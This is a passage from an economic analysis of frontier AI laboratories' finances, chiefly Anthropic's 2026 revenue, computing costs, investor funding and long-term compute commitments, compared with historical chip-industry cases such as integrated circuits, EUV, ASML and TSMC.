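CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing bill at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, which leaves about $9.9 billion for July to September, more than in the whole first half. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third.

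Anthropic explained its $567 million third-quarter operating loss by saying it had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which "costs significantly more" than capacity it books years ahead (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The quarter also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

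Headlines about Anthropic's losses gave much larger figures, such as a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. About $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, not from research spending. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, so its value rises with the company's, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss for the borrower.

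### OpenAI's costs and the growth of both companies

OpenAI had $13.1 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025, according to audited accounts reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's, in billions of dollars. Anthropic's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

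| | Revenue | Operating costs | Costs covered by revenue | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | 34.0 | 38% | about 16 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 11% | not known |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.6 | 12.7 | 36% | about 6.5 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 96% | 18.8 |

OpenAI was almost three times as large as Anthropic in 2025, but its customers covered nearly the same share of its costs.

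The computing figure for OpenAI comes from press reports cited in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. Epoch AI also cites reports that Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was about $6.5 billion, just over 40% of OpenAI's. The prospectus supports this figure. Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2025, including about $2.05 billion in the third quarter. A fourth quarter at the same rate would have brought the year's total to $6.4 billion.

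OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on computing in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion, or 57% of OpenAI's planned spending.

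The amount of computing has grown faster than spending on it. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use, at about fourfold a year. Chips also deliver roughly 30% more computing per dollar each year. A fourfold increase in computing should therefore cost about 3.1 times as much (4 ÷ 1.3), which is close to the growth in OpenAI's budget from $16 billion to $50 billion.

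Growth at this rate will reach a limit within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry that supplies them. Continued fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

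This limits growth in computing, but research could continue beyond that limit. A laboratory with a flat budget could still train new models, and its money would buy somewhat more computing each year as chips improved.

### Revenue

Laboratories often report a run rate, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic's run rate has changed so quickly that a figure is hard to interpret without its date.

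| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | About $4 billion | Press report, no source named |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | Epoch AI |
| End of March 2026 | $30 billion | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Nearly $45 billion | Press report, no source named |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $46 billion | Filed revenue × 4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | Filed revenue × 4 |

The earlier figures agree well with the filed accounts. If Anthropic's run rate rose steadily from $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter, it averaged $19.5 billion. Its actual revenue for the quarter was $4.7 billion, an annual rate of $18.9 billion.

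A run rate is still a poor guide to the following year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and 47% between the second and third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when customers preferred OpenAI's models, and expects growth to pick up again. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

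OpenAI disputes how Anthropic counts its revenue. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, the cloud company keeps a fee. Anthropic records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as a cost. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI told its investors and staff that this method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that accounting rules allow the method because it sets the price and provides the service. The method doesn't change the operating loss, but it does affect comparisons of size, since Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would have been about a sixth lower if it had excluded the fees.

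### Large customers and coding products

Two customers, which Anthropic did not name, each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers together supplied about 25% of revenue, or $8.3 billion, and none supplied more than 10%, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

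Anthropic's customer concentration therefore fell while its sales to large customers rose. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 in the past year grew from about 950 to 11,900, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. More than half of the Fortune 500 were among the 11,900.

Existing customers supplied much of the growth. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that for every $100 a group of customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, after allowing for those who had left. Many have no long-term contract, however, and can cut their spending as quickly as they raised it.

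Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 were probably coding products. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) cites an earlier report in The Information that two customers supplied $1.2 billion of a revenue run rate of about $4 billion. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor, an AI code editor, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but neither has been confirmed.

If the guess is right, almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from derived demand, since the makers of both products charge programmers for tools that run on other companies' models. Both products also let users switch between Claude and rival models. Anthropic has since built up its own coding tool, Claude Code, which it sells directly to programmers in competition with these customers.

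Laboratories can also drop customers. In August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, after SpaceX, which owns the rival laboratory xAI, had agreed to buy Cursor. A laboratory can thus lose a large customer's spending for reasons unrelated to the quality or price of its models. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, so if Cursor is still among its largest customers, one company controls both an important source of Anthropic's income and part of its computing supply.

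Some interruptions come from governments. Jan Karstens, an executive at the software company Avantra, told ITPro that Anthropic was ordered in the summer of 2026 to bar foreign nationals from its most capable models, and that it could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone.

Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated in a few sales channels, which customer counts don't show. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through them in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The end users are thousands of separate businesses, so losing one of them wouldn't eliminate half of Anthropic's demand. But the cloud companies bill those businesses, see Anthropic's prices and sell competing models.

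The cloud companies also take a growing amount of money from Claude sales. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude they sold, $351 million in all. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sold about $7.8 billion through cloud companies, and its fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion. If the cloud companies received all of that increase, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar. Their actual share is uncertain because Anthropic also pays other partners.

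### Government purchases

Governments buy much less from AI laboratories than they once bought from chipmakers. The US federal government bought 94% of American integrated circuits in 1963. In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each received the full amount that year, the total would have been about 2% of their combined revenue.

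The $200 million is the most one department can spend under its contract, and other agencies buy AI too, some of it through cloud companies. Anthropic's prospectus gives a looser upper limit. If no customer supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, a government counted as one customer spent at most $3.3 billion with the company. Separate agencies might count as separate customers, so the total could be higher, but there is no evidence in the accounts that governments are paying for much of the research.

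### Investors' money

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of September 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that more than $90 billion of this came in the first five months of the year. Customers had paid the company about $38 billion since the start of 2023, so at first glance investors seem to have supplied most of the money.

But Anthropic still held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Subtracting that from everything it had received leaves roughly $48 billion spent, and customers had paid it $38 billion, about four-fifths of that amount. This rough count ignores interest and unpaid bills, and it doesn't show when the money came in. Investors paid for the models of 2024 and 2025, before there were enough customers to cover them, while customers paid for most of the research in 2026.

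Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the share sales raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from a separate sale to large technology companies. Anthropic's founders sold about 2% of the shares in the public offering, so the company received about $105 billion before fees. The public can now invest in frontier AI research without buying any AI products.

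### Suppliers that fund their own buyer

The buyers in the $26 billion sale were mostly Anthropic's suppliers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) names AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) lists Amazon instead of TSMC. The 2012 investment went the other way, with chipmakers buying shares in their supplier, ASML.

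These arrangements can be hard to follow because the same money moves in both directions. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a laboratory, and the laboratory agrees to rent $10 billion of computing from it. The cash returns to the cloud company as the laboratory uses the machines. If providing the computing costs $6 billion, the cloud company has in effect paid $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. It also reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

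The laboratory gets computing for its research years before it has the revenue to pay for it. If the laboratory succeeds, the cloud company owns part of a valuable business that is also a large customer, but if it fails, the cloud company loses both the value of its shares and a buyer for its data centres. Critics call such arrangements circular deals and object mainly that they can make demand look stronger than it is.

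Amazon's deal with Anthropic is only partly circular. Amazon had invested about $18 billion by October 2026 and had promised up to $15 billion more under certain conditions. Anthropic agreed to spend $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, that will cover only 30% of Anthropic's commitment, and Anthropic will have to get the other $77 billion from customers or other investors.

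Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the price of the public offering, over five times what it had invested. Google's stake was also worth more than $100 billion. These gains give both companies a reason to keep supplying Anthropic even though it competes with their own models.

OpenAI also relies heavily on an investor, Microsoft, for its computing. In 2025 OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, and it paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft has owned a large stake in OpenAI for years, so part of the money it invested came back as payments for its data centres.

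### Promises to buy computing

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in non-cancellable commitments to buy computing. By November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, though this broader total includes some agreements that are conditional or cancellable. OpenAI had probably committed more. 龙 reported in September that Anthropic had secured $517 billion of computing in eleven months and was still behind OpenAI.

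The contracts are long because data centres take time to build. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and its revenue can more than double in one quarter. If it orders too little, it has to rent machines at short notice, as it did in the third quarter, or turn customers away. If it orders too much, it has to pay for machines that no customers are paying to use. It can give spare machines to its researchers, but research doesn't bring in money straight away.

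Anthropic can end its lease with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. But its $121.3 billion agreement with Google and its $44.9 billion agreement with Microsoft require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

About $447.5 billion of the total falls due by the end of 2030. Anthropic's cash and share sale proceeds come to about $237 billion, so it needs roughly $210 billion more from its business or from new investors. Whether it can earn that much depends mainly on its revenue holding up.

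If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion. If sales costs and partner fees also kept their first-half share of revenue, and staff and other costs stayed at their first-half level, about $185 billion would be left for computing. Adding the $237 billion gives $422 billion, about $25 billion short of the commitments due by then. Anthropic could probably borrow that much, but it would have used up its cash and still have about $448 billion of commitments to meet after 2030.

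If revenue fell to half the third-quarter level, the shortfall by 2030 would be about $140 billion. Anthropic could reduce it by ending the SpaceX lease and cutting staff, but its largest suppliers would still have to accept lower payments or put in more money.

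## How far the chip cases carry over to AI laboratories

All the chip cases had a wealthy buyer or investor, but only some led to a lasting product. The table compares the main ones with Anthropic, the AI laboratory with the best accounts. The cost column uses whatever figures exist for each case, so the growth rates are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Number of payers | Funding channel | Growth of cost per year | Length of commitment | Supplier's market power | Payers' own end market | Outcome |
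|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, 1962–1964 | One government | Purchases at high prices | 75% (federal purchases, 1962–1968) | Order by order | Low, several suppliers | None, own missiles and spacecraft | Other buyers overtook the government in 1967 |
| VHSIC, 1979–1988 | One government | Research contracts | Not known | Three years in the last phase | Low, several contractors | None, own weapons | Working chips, in one weapon system by 1988 |
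| EUV LLC, 1997–2004 | Three chipmakers, later six | Research payments | Fixed budget | Three years, then extended | Low, laboratories needed a sponsor | Mainly computers | Test machine, no product |
| ASML, 2013–2017 | Three chipmakers | Research payments, share purchases | 9% (ASML's research) | Five years | Only maker of EUV machines | Phones and computers | Mass production from 2019, 13 years late |
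| 450 mm wafers, 2008–2016 | Five chipmakers, New York State, toolmakers | Consortium, Intel's payments to ASML | Not known | Five years | Many toolmakers, all needed | Phones and computers | Abandoned |
| TSMC's fabs, 2018–2022 | Ten customers for about 70% of sales | Ordinary purchases | 17% (TSMC's research) | Orders, with fabs built on forecasts | High, few rivals | Phones, computers, data centres | Two new generations |
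| GlobalFoundries, to 2018 | One state investor | Owner's capital | Not known | About ten years | Low, behind TSMC and Samsung | None | Dropped 7 nm |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Five customers for about 25% of sales | Payment by use, investors' money | 329% (computing) | Often none from customers | Moderate, close rivals | Software and office work | Revenue covers 96% of costs |

### The case for the analogy

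Other writers have compared AI laboratories with chipmakers, mainly to predict how many sellers will survive. tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, starts from Rock's law and counts 26 foundries that made 130-nanometre chips in the early 2000s and three that made 7-nanometre chips in 2020. If larger training runs keep producing better models, tmychow expects the number of AI laboratories to fall in the same way. Agentic Insighter's *Pattern Recognition* also sees Rock's law returning, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the position that TSMC holds in chipmaking. The table compares the buyers, which neither of these works does.

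In the chip cases that worked, a small group of buyers was enough. The American government was almost the only customer for integrated circuits for three years, and TSMC relied on ten customers for most of its sales while it built some of the most expensive factories in the world. AI laboratories have very large customers too. Sacra, which compiles company data, reports figures that put the top five customers' share of Anthropic's revenue at 21% in the third quarter of 2026, which comes to about $3.6 billion. If serving and selling took 34% of that, as they did of revenue in the first half of the year, about $2.3 billion was left for research and other costs. That is roughly what Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML for research over five years, after adjusting for inflation.

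A government can also start a market that private buyers later take over. From 1962 to 1964, the US government bought integrated circuits worth roughly $600 million in today's money, which gave suppliers the experience to make chips that computer makers could afford. Governments have hardly tried this with AI laboratories, so a government that needed frontier AI as badly as the Air Force needed lighter guidance computers could make a large difference.

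Buyers also pay high prices when they have no good alternative. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* describes leading-edge manufacturing as a premium tier whose customers build such valuable systems that they "do not negotiate on the per-transistor premium". It argues that AI gave chipmakers a new reason to keep shrinking transistors after the original reason, a falling cost per transistor, had weakened. If a few companies or governments valued the best AI model as highly as these customers value leading-edge chips, they could pay for its successor without waiting for demand from the general public.

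### How long the buyers' money would last

AI research costs have grown far faster than chip costs. The cost of a fab rose about 12% a year from 1997 to 2022, while Anthropic's research budget rose about fivefold in one year. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that spending on computing for frontier AI systems grew 3.1-fold a year for about 15 years.

The implications for narrow demand depend on how much more the buyers could pay. When GPT-4.5 was new, tmychow estimated that a training run in 2028 would need a data centre costing $152 billion to $304 billion. The lower figure would have used up all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. A simpler test, which neither tmychow nor Agentic Insighter uses, is how many years a given group of buyers could keep up.

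Let C be the cost of research this year, and M the most that buyers would pay towards it in a year, after the cost of serving them. C grows by a factor g each year and M by a factor b. After t years, research costs C × g^t and the most that buyers would pay is M × b^t. The two are equal when (g/b)^t = M/C, which gives

t = ln(M/C) / ln(g/b)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula applies when M is larger than C and g is larger than b. If b is at least as large as g, the buyers can keep up indefinitely.

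Suppose research costs $30 billion a year and the buyers would pay up to $200 billion, so that M/C is 6.7. If the cost doubles every year and the buyers' limit grows 20%, the cost reaches the limit in 3.7 years. If the cost grows 19% a year, as under Rock's law, and the limit grows 10%, it takes 24 years. At the rates Thompson and Spanuth measured for chipmaking, 13% for costs and 5% for the market, it takes 26 years. Starting from the same ratio, a chip industry would have had decades to find new customers.

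Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of C. The company spent $9.74 billion on research in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent in that period. Spending rose again in the third quarter, when operating costs were $17.5 billion. Serving and selling would have taken $5.8 billion of that if their share of revenue was the same as in the first half. Subtracting this and the $2.0 billion donation charge leaves $9.7 billion, or about $39 billion a year. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because it includes administration and some of the expensive short-notice computing may have served customers.

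M is much less certain. Anthropic's revenue already exceeds its serving and selling costs by about $45 billion a year, so M is at least that. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the company's computing commitments. An M of $200 billion corresponds to revenue of about $300 billion at Anthropic's present margins, so it is a reasonable test of whether the plan can work. The table starts with that value of M, a g of 3.1, which also matches the planned growth in OpenAI's computing budget, and a b of 1.2.

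| Assumption changed | Years the money lasts |
|---|---|
| None (C = $39 billion, M = $200 billion, g = 3.1, b = 1.2) | 1.7 |
| M = $45 billion, what customers pay now | 0.15 |
| M = $400 billion | 2.5 |
| M = $1 trillion | 3.4 |
| b = 2 | 3.7 |
| g = 1.8 | 4.0 |
| g = 1.3 | 20 |
| b = g or more | No limit |

Doubling what the buyers would pay adds only about nine months of growth, because the laboratories' costs rise so quickly. When demand is narrow, the rate at which those costs rise therefore matters much more than how rich the buyers are.

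Costs may already be set to grow more slowly. According to CNN Chile, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is about 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter computing bill, hence the g of 1.8 in the table. This is a minimum, since Anthropic can still rent more machines at short notice.

Faster growth in what buyers would pay is the most favourable possibility. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its third-quarter pace, it would probably grow faster than the company's costs. But sales can rise quickly while customers are discovering a product and then level off near M. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. If M grew several-fold a year, it would probably be because many more people and firms had found uses for AI, but the narrow-demand argument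 is supposed to work without that wider use.

Anthropic's largest customers could not pay for its research by themselves for long. The top five contribute about $9 billion a year after serving and selling costs, so they would have to spend more than four times as much today to cover it, and three times that a year later. A government taking over the role Washington had in the early 1960s would face a similar problem. Washington's chip purchases averaged about $200 million a year in today's money, and one laboratory's research now costs about 200 times that.

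In chipmaking, rivals' exits also helped the survivors pay. Thompson and Spanuth's figures imply that exits and market growth together raised each survivor's sales by about 20% a year, while costs rose 13%, so b in the formula was larger than g for as long as firms kept leaving. AI laboratories can consolidate too, but consolidation would help them less. If four equal laboratories shared the market and three dropped out, the survivor's M would quadruple, which would let it keep paying for another year and a half at the starting case's growth rates.

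The formula assumes constant growth, which can't continue for long at these rates. Korinek and Vipra point out that no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever, and that simple extrapolation would lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. Once buyers' payments stop keeping up with a laboratory's budget, the budget can grow only as fast as those payments. Predictions of when that will happen are also somewhat doubtful. Anthropic, a much smaller company than Microsoft, has since signed commitments of about $447.5 billion that fall due by the end of 2030, far more than the sums that looked daunting for Microsoft. Investors and suppliers, rather than customers, made that possible.

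### Would automated research cost less?

AI systems already do part of the research this money pays for, which could reduce C. But Anthropic's research budget has risen steeply while Claude has taken over most of the company's coding.

Research computing took at least 61% of Anthropic's research budget in the first half of 2026, so salaries and everything else came to 39% at most. Removing all of that other spending would extend the starting case by about six months. Replacing researchers with AI systems would extend it by less, because those systems would need computing of their own.

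AI could save more by getting better results from each dollar, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully. Suppose it doubled the progress made per research dollar every year. A laboratory content with its present rate of progress would need its budget to grow only 1.55-fold a year instead of 3.1-fold, and the money would last 6.4 years instead of 1.7.

Competition makes laboratories unlikely to cut their research budgets when research becomes more productive. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If every laboratory's research becomes twice as productive, one that halves its budget makes the same progress as before while the others progress twice as fast. Laboratories would probably do more research for the same money, with C still set by what each can raise.

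ASML's experience supports the same conclusion. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that few investors had noticed, released a capable and inexpensive model, and ASML's Christophe Fouquet had to answer investors' questions about it. He described falling costs as an opportunity for ASML and its peers (Fortune, 2025). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but ASML's sales have grown rapidly since. The chip industry's research is a poor guide to the effects of falling costs because it never became cheaper per unit of progress.

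An agreement among the laboratories could turn a productivity gain into a saving. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is willing to slow down only if the whole industry does, and that the one measure it will take alone is letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Safety can also hold back spending at a single firm. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Without an agreement, automation helps pay for research mainly if it raises M, by producing models that do more valuable work.

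### Customers who can switch

When ASML asked its customers for money in 2012, no other company was still building EUV machines. AI customers can switch models far more easily. tmychow found that models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, stayed among the five most used for an average of just over six weeks and a median of three.

Korinek and Vipra described the same problem in 2024. On a leaderboard built from users' votes, the top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one on a given request. They thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price just covers the unit cost. Under Bertrand competition, the margin p − c in the formula N × (p − c) ≥ K + R falls to zero, so no number of customers can pay for research.

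Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares models to something less flattering than chips, the steel bars in reinforced concrete. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year. Matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions cost $30 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in early 2023 and now costs less than 10 cents. He also quotes David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who expects prices to fall to marginal cost, as they have for airlines.

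But those prices are for a fixed level of capability, and customers at the frontier keep moving to better models. State of the Future's *The House/Fab Always Wins* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at double its predecessor's price and that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from under 40% to over 70% in a year. It attributes this to agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks and use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chat. Anthropic's accounts show an even steeper rise. The leading laboratories no longer have the near-zero margins of 2024, even if the shortage of computing explains part of the change.

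Price cuts still happen. Tom's Hardware reports that in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Anthropic said it had kept its margins by making the model more efficient as well as cheaper.

A laboratory's pricing power seems to depend on staying ahead. Chinese laboratories let anyone run many of their models. According to *The Warring States Period*, these laboratories can't charge premium prices, and the companies that host their models for Western customers keep a significant share of the revenue. A laboratory therefore can't cut its research and rely on its profit margin for long, any more than Moore's chipmakers could.

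Customer switching is more dangerous for one laboratory than for AI research as a whole. A customer who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI is still paying for frontier research, provided the two don't cut prices to compete for customers. Chips improved quickly even though NASA deliberately ordered from several suppliers, so a monopoly wasn't necessary in every chip case either. Some customers may also be becoming less likely to switch. According to Financial Express, over half of the customers spending $100,000 or more a year used both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

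Uncover Alpha, an investment newsletter, predicts a different kind of switching. People now use the best model for everything, even summarizing emails, but the newsletter expects them to move most of this work to cheaper models once they start comparing results per dollar. They would then use frontier models only for the hardest tasks.

Chipmaking has already split in this way, and many chips are still made with older generations of technology. TSMC did very well from the split, but it made chips for phones that sold in the hundreds of millions. A frontier laboratory would have to recover its whole research budget from revenue on hard tasks, unless it also won customers for cheap tasks with smaller models.

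### Commitments that run one way

Intel still owed ASML the promised research money after work stopped on the project that Intel had mostly chosen. Few AI customers have made a promise like that. Financial Express reports that Anthropic gets most of its revenue from customers who pay by use, and that the company expects this to continue.

Anthropic has large, long-term obligations, including $69.8 billion due within twelve months, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, or one and a half times that revenue.

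ICLE describes chip foundries and their customers as dependent on each other, because both make investments that are useful only within the relationship. A designer that has adapted a chip to TSMC's process would have to redo much of the work to move it to Samsung. A software company that changes AI models mostly has to rewrite its instructions and test the results, so it is less dependent on its supplier.

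Even so, chip buyers often promised less than the 2012 deal suggests. The Apollo laboratory's first order to Fairchild was for 100 chips, and TSMC builds fabs on forecasts. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC saying it checks those forecasts by asking its customers' customers, the companies that run data centres. They replied that they had begun planning their power supplies five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. But their answers, like ASML's order book, partly reflect the AI laboratories' own plans.

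Suppliers who are also investors partly make up for the missing commitments. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton University's CITP, describes cloud companies and the laboratories they back as "deeply integrated coalitions". Amazon and Google, which both supply and invest in Anthropic, therefore have good reason to let it pay later in a bad year.

ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral when it led the laboratory's 2025 funding round, according to TechInsights' *ASML’s Mistral AI investment strategy*. That is nearly as much as Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised in 2012 for ASML's own research, but those three companies already had profitable products to sell. A laboratory funded by its suppliers still has to earn their money back from its customers.

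### Where the buyers get their money

Most of the large chip buyers were spending money the public had paid for phones and computers. Even AI processors depended on those sales. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, SemiAnalysis reports that consumer electronics were the main source of demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre generation until 2026, when it expected AI to take the majority. Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel were among the early customers, so phone and computer buyers paid for much of the time TSMC spent learning to make these chips well.

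AI laboratories' business customers also have customers. A bank that uses Claude to write software can recover the cost from its account holders, who may never use an AI product themselves. This supports the narrow-demand argument, because the public doesn't have to adopt AI directly. But many firms still have to find AI useful, or a few have to find it extraordinarily valuable.

Spending on coding tools gives a rough idea of how many users Anthropic might need to pay for its research. R&D World cites figures from the software company Jellyfish that put Claude Code bills among early adopters at $252 a month per developer. That is about $3,000 a year, of which roughly $2,000 would be left after serving and selling costs. At that rate, Anthropic would need almost 20 million developers to cover research of $39 billion a year. If research costs grew 3.1-fold over the following year, it would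 need 60 million, probably more than the number of people who write software for a living. Either the bill per developer would have to rise steeply or many people in other occupations would have to become paying users.

Some customers may be unable to pay much more. State of the Future reports that gross margins at companies that sell applications built on AI models have fallen from above 80% to between 50% and 60%, as they spend more of their revenue on the models. These companies can raise prices only if their own customers accept it.

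Anthropic's recent growth has come from spreading its sales more widely. Its top five customers supplied 21% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from an implied share of about 29% in the first half. Because it has thousands of paying businesses, it isn't a clean test of how demand from a few buyers affects a laboratory.

### The failures

The seven chip cases in the table and EUV's three abandoned rivals make ten cases. Integrated circuits, ASML and TSMC clearly succeeded. VHSIC and EUV LLC produced technology that worked but reached few or no users while the programmes lasted. Sponsors abandoned the other five. Mass-market demand already supported ASML and TSMC, and integrated circuits gained mass-market buyers within a few years. The true failure rate is probably higher, since the count omits unrecorded projects.

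AI laboratories have started to fail too, so it is easier to avoid judging only from the survivors. tmychow describes dozens that rose and fell in three years. Korinek and Vipra describe several deals in 2024 that resembled takeovers. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Earlier investment from Microsoft and Nvidia didn't keep Inflection independent.

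Chipmaking kept advancing after 157-nanometre light failed and after GlobalFoundries left the leading edge. AI research could likewise survive the loss of a laboratory, since rival laboratories would hire its staff and serve its customers.

The potential losses from a failure are much larger in AI, however. The chip industry lost hundreds of millions of dollars on 157-nanometre light, while the failure of a laboratory of Anthropic's size would leave its suppliers with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts that perhaps nobody else would want.

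Investors are still funding more AI firms and methods than customers alone would support. *The Warring States Period* reports that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu recently raised $4 billion and its competitor DeepSeek more than $7 billion, although revenue at Chinese laboratories has grown slowly. Mubadala funded GlobalFoundries in much the same way until it wanted a return.
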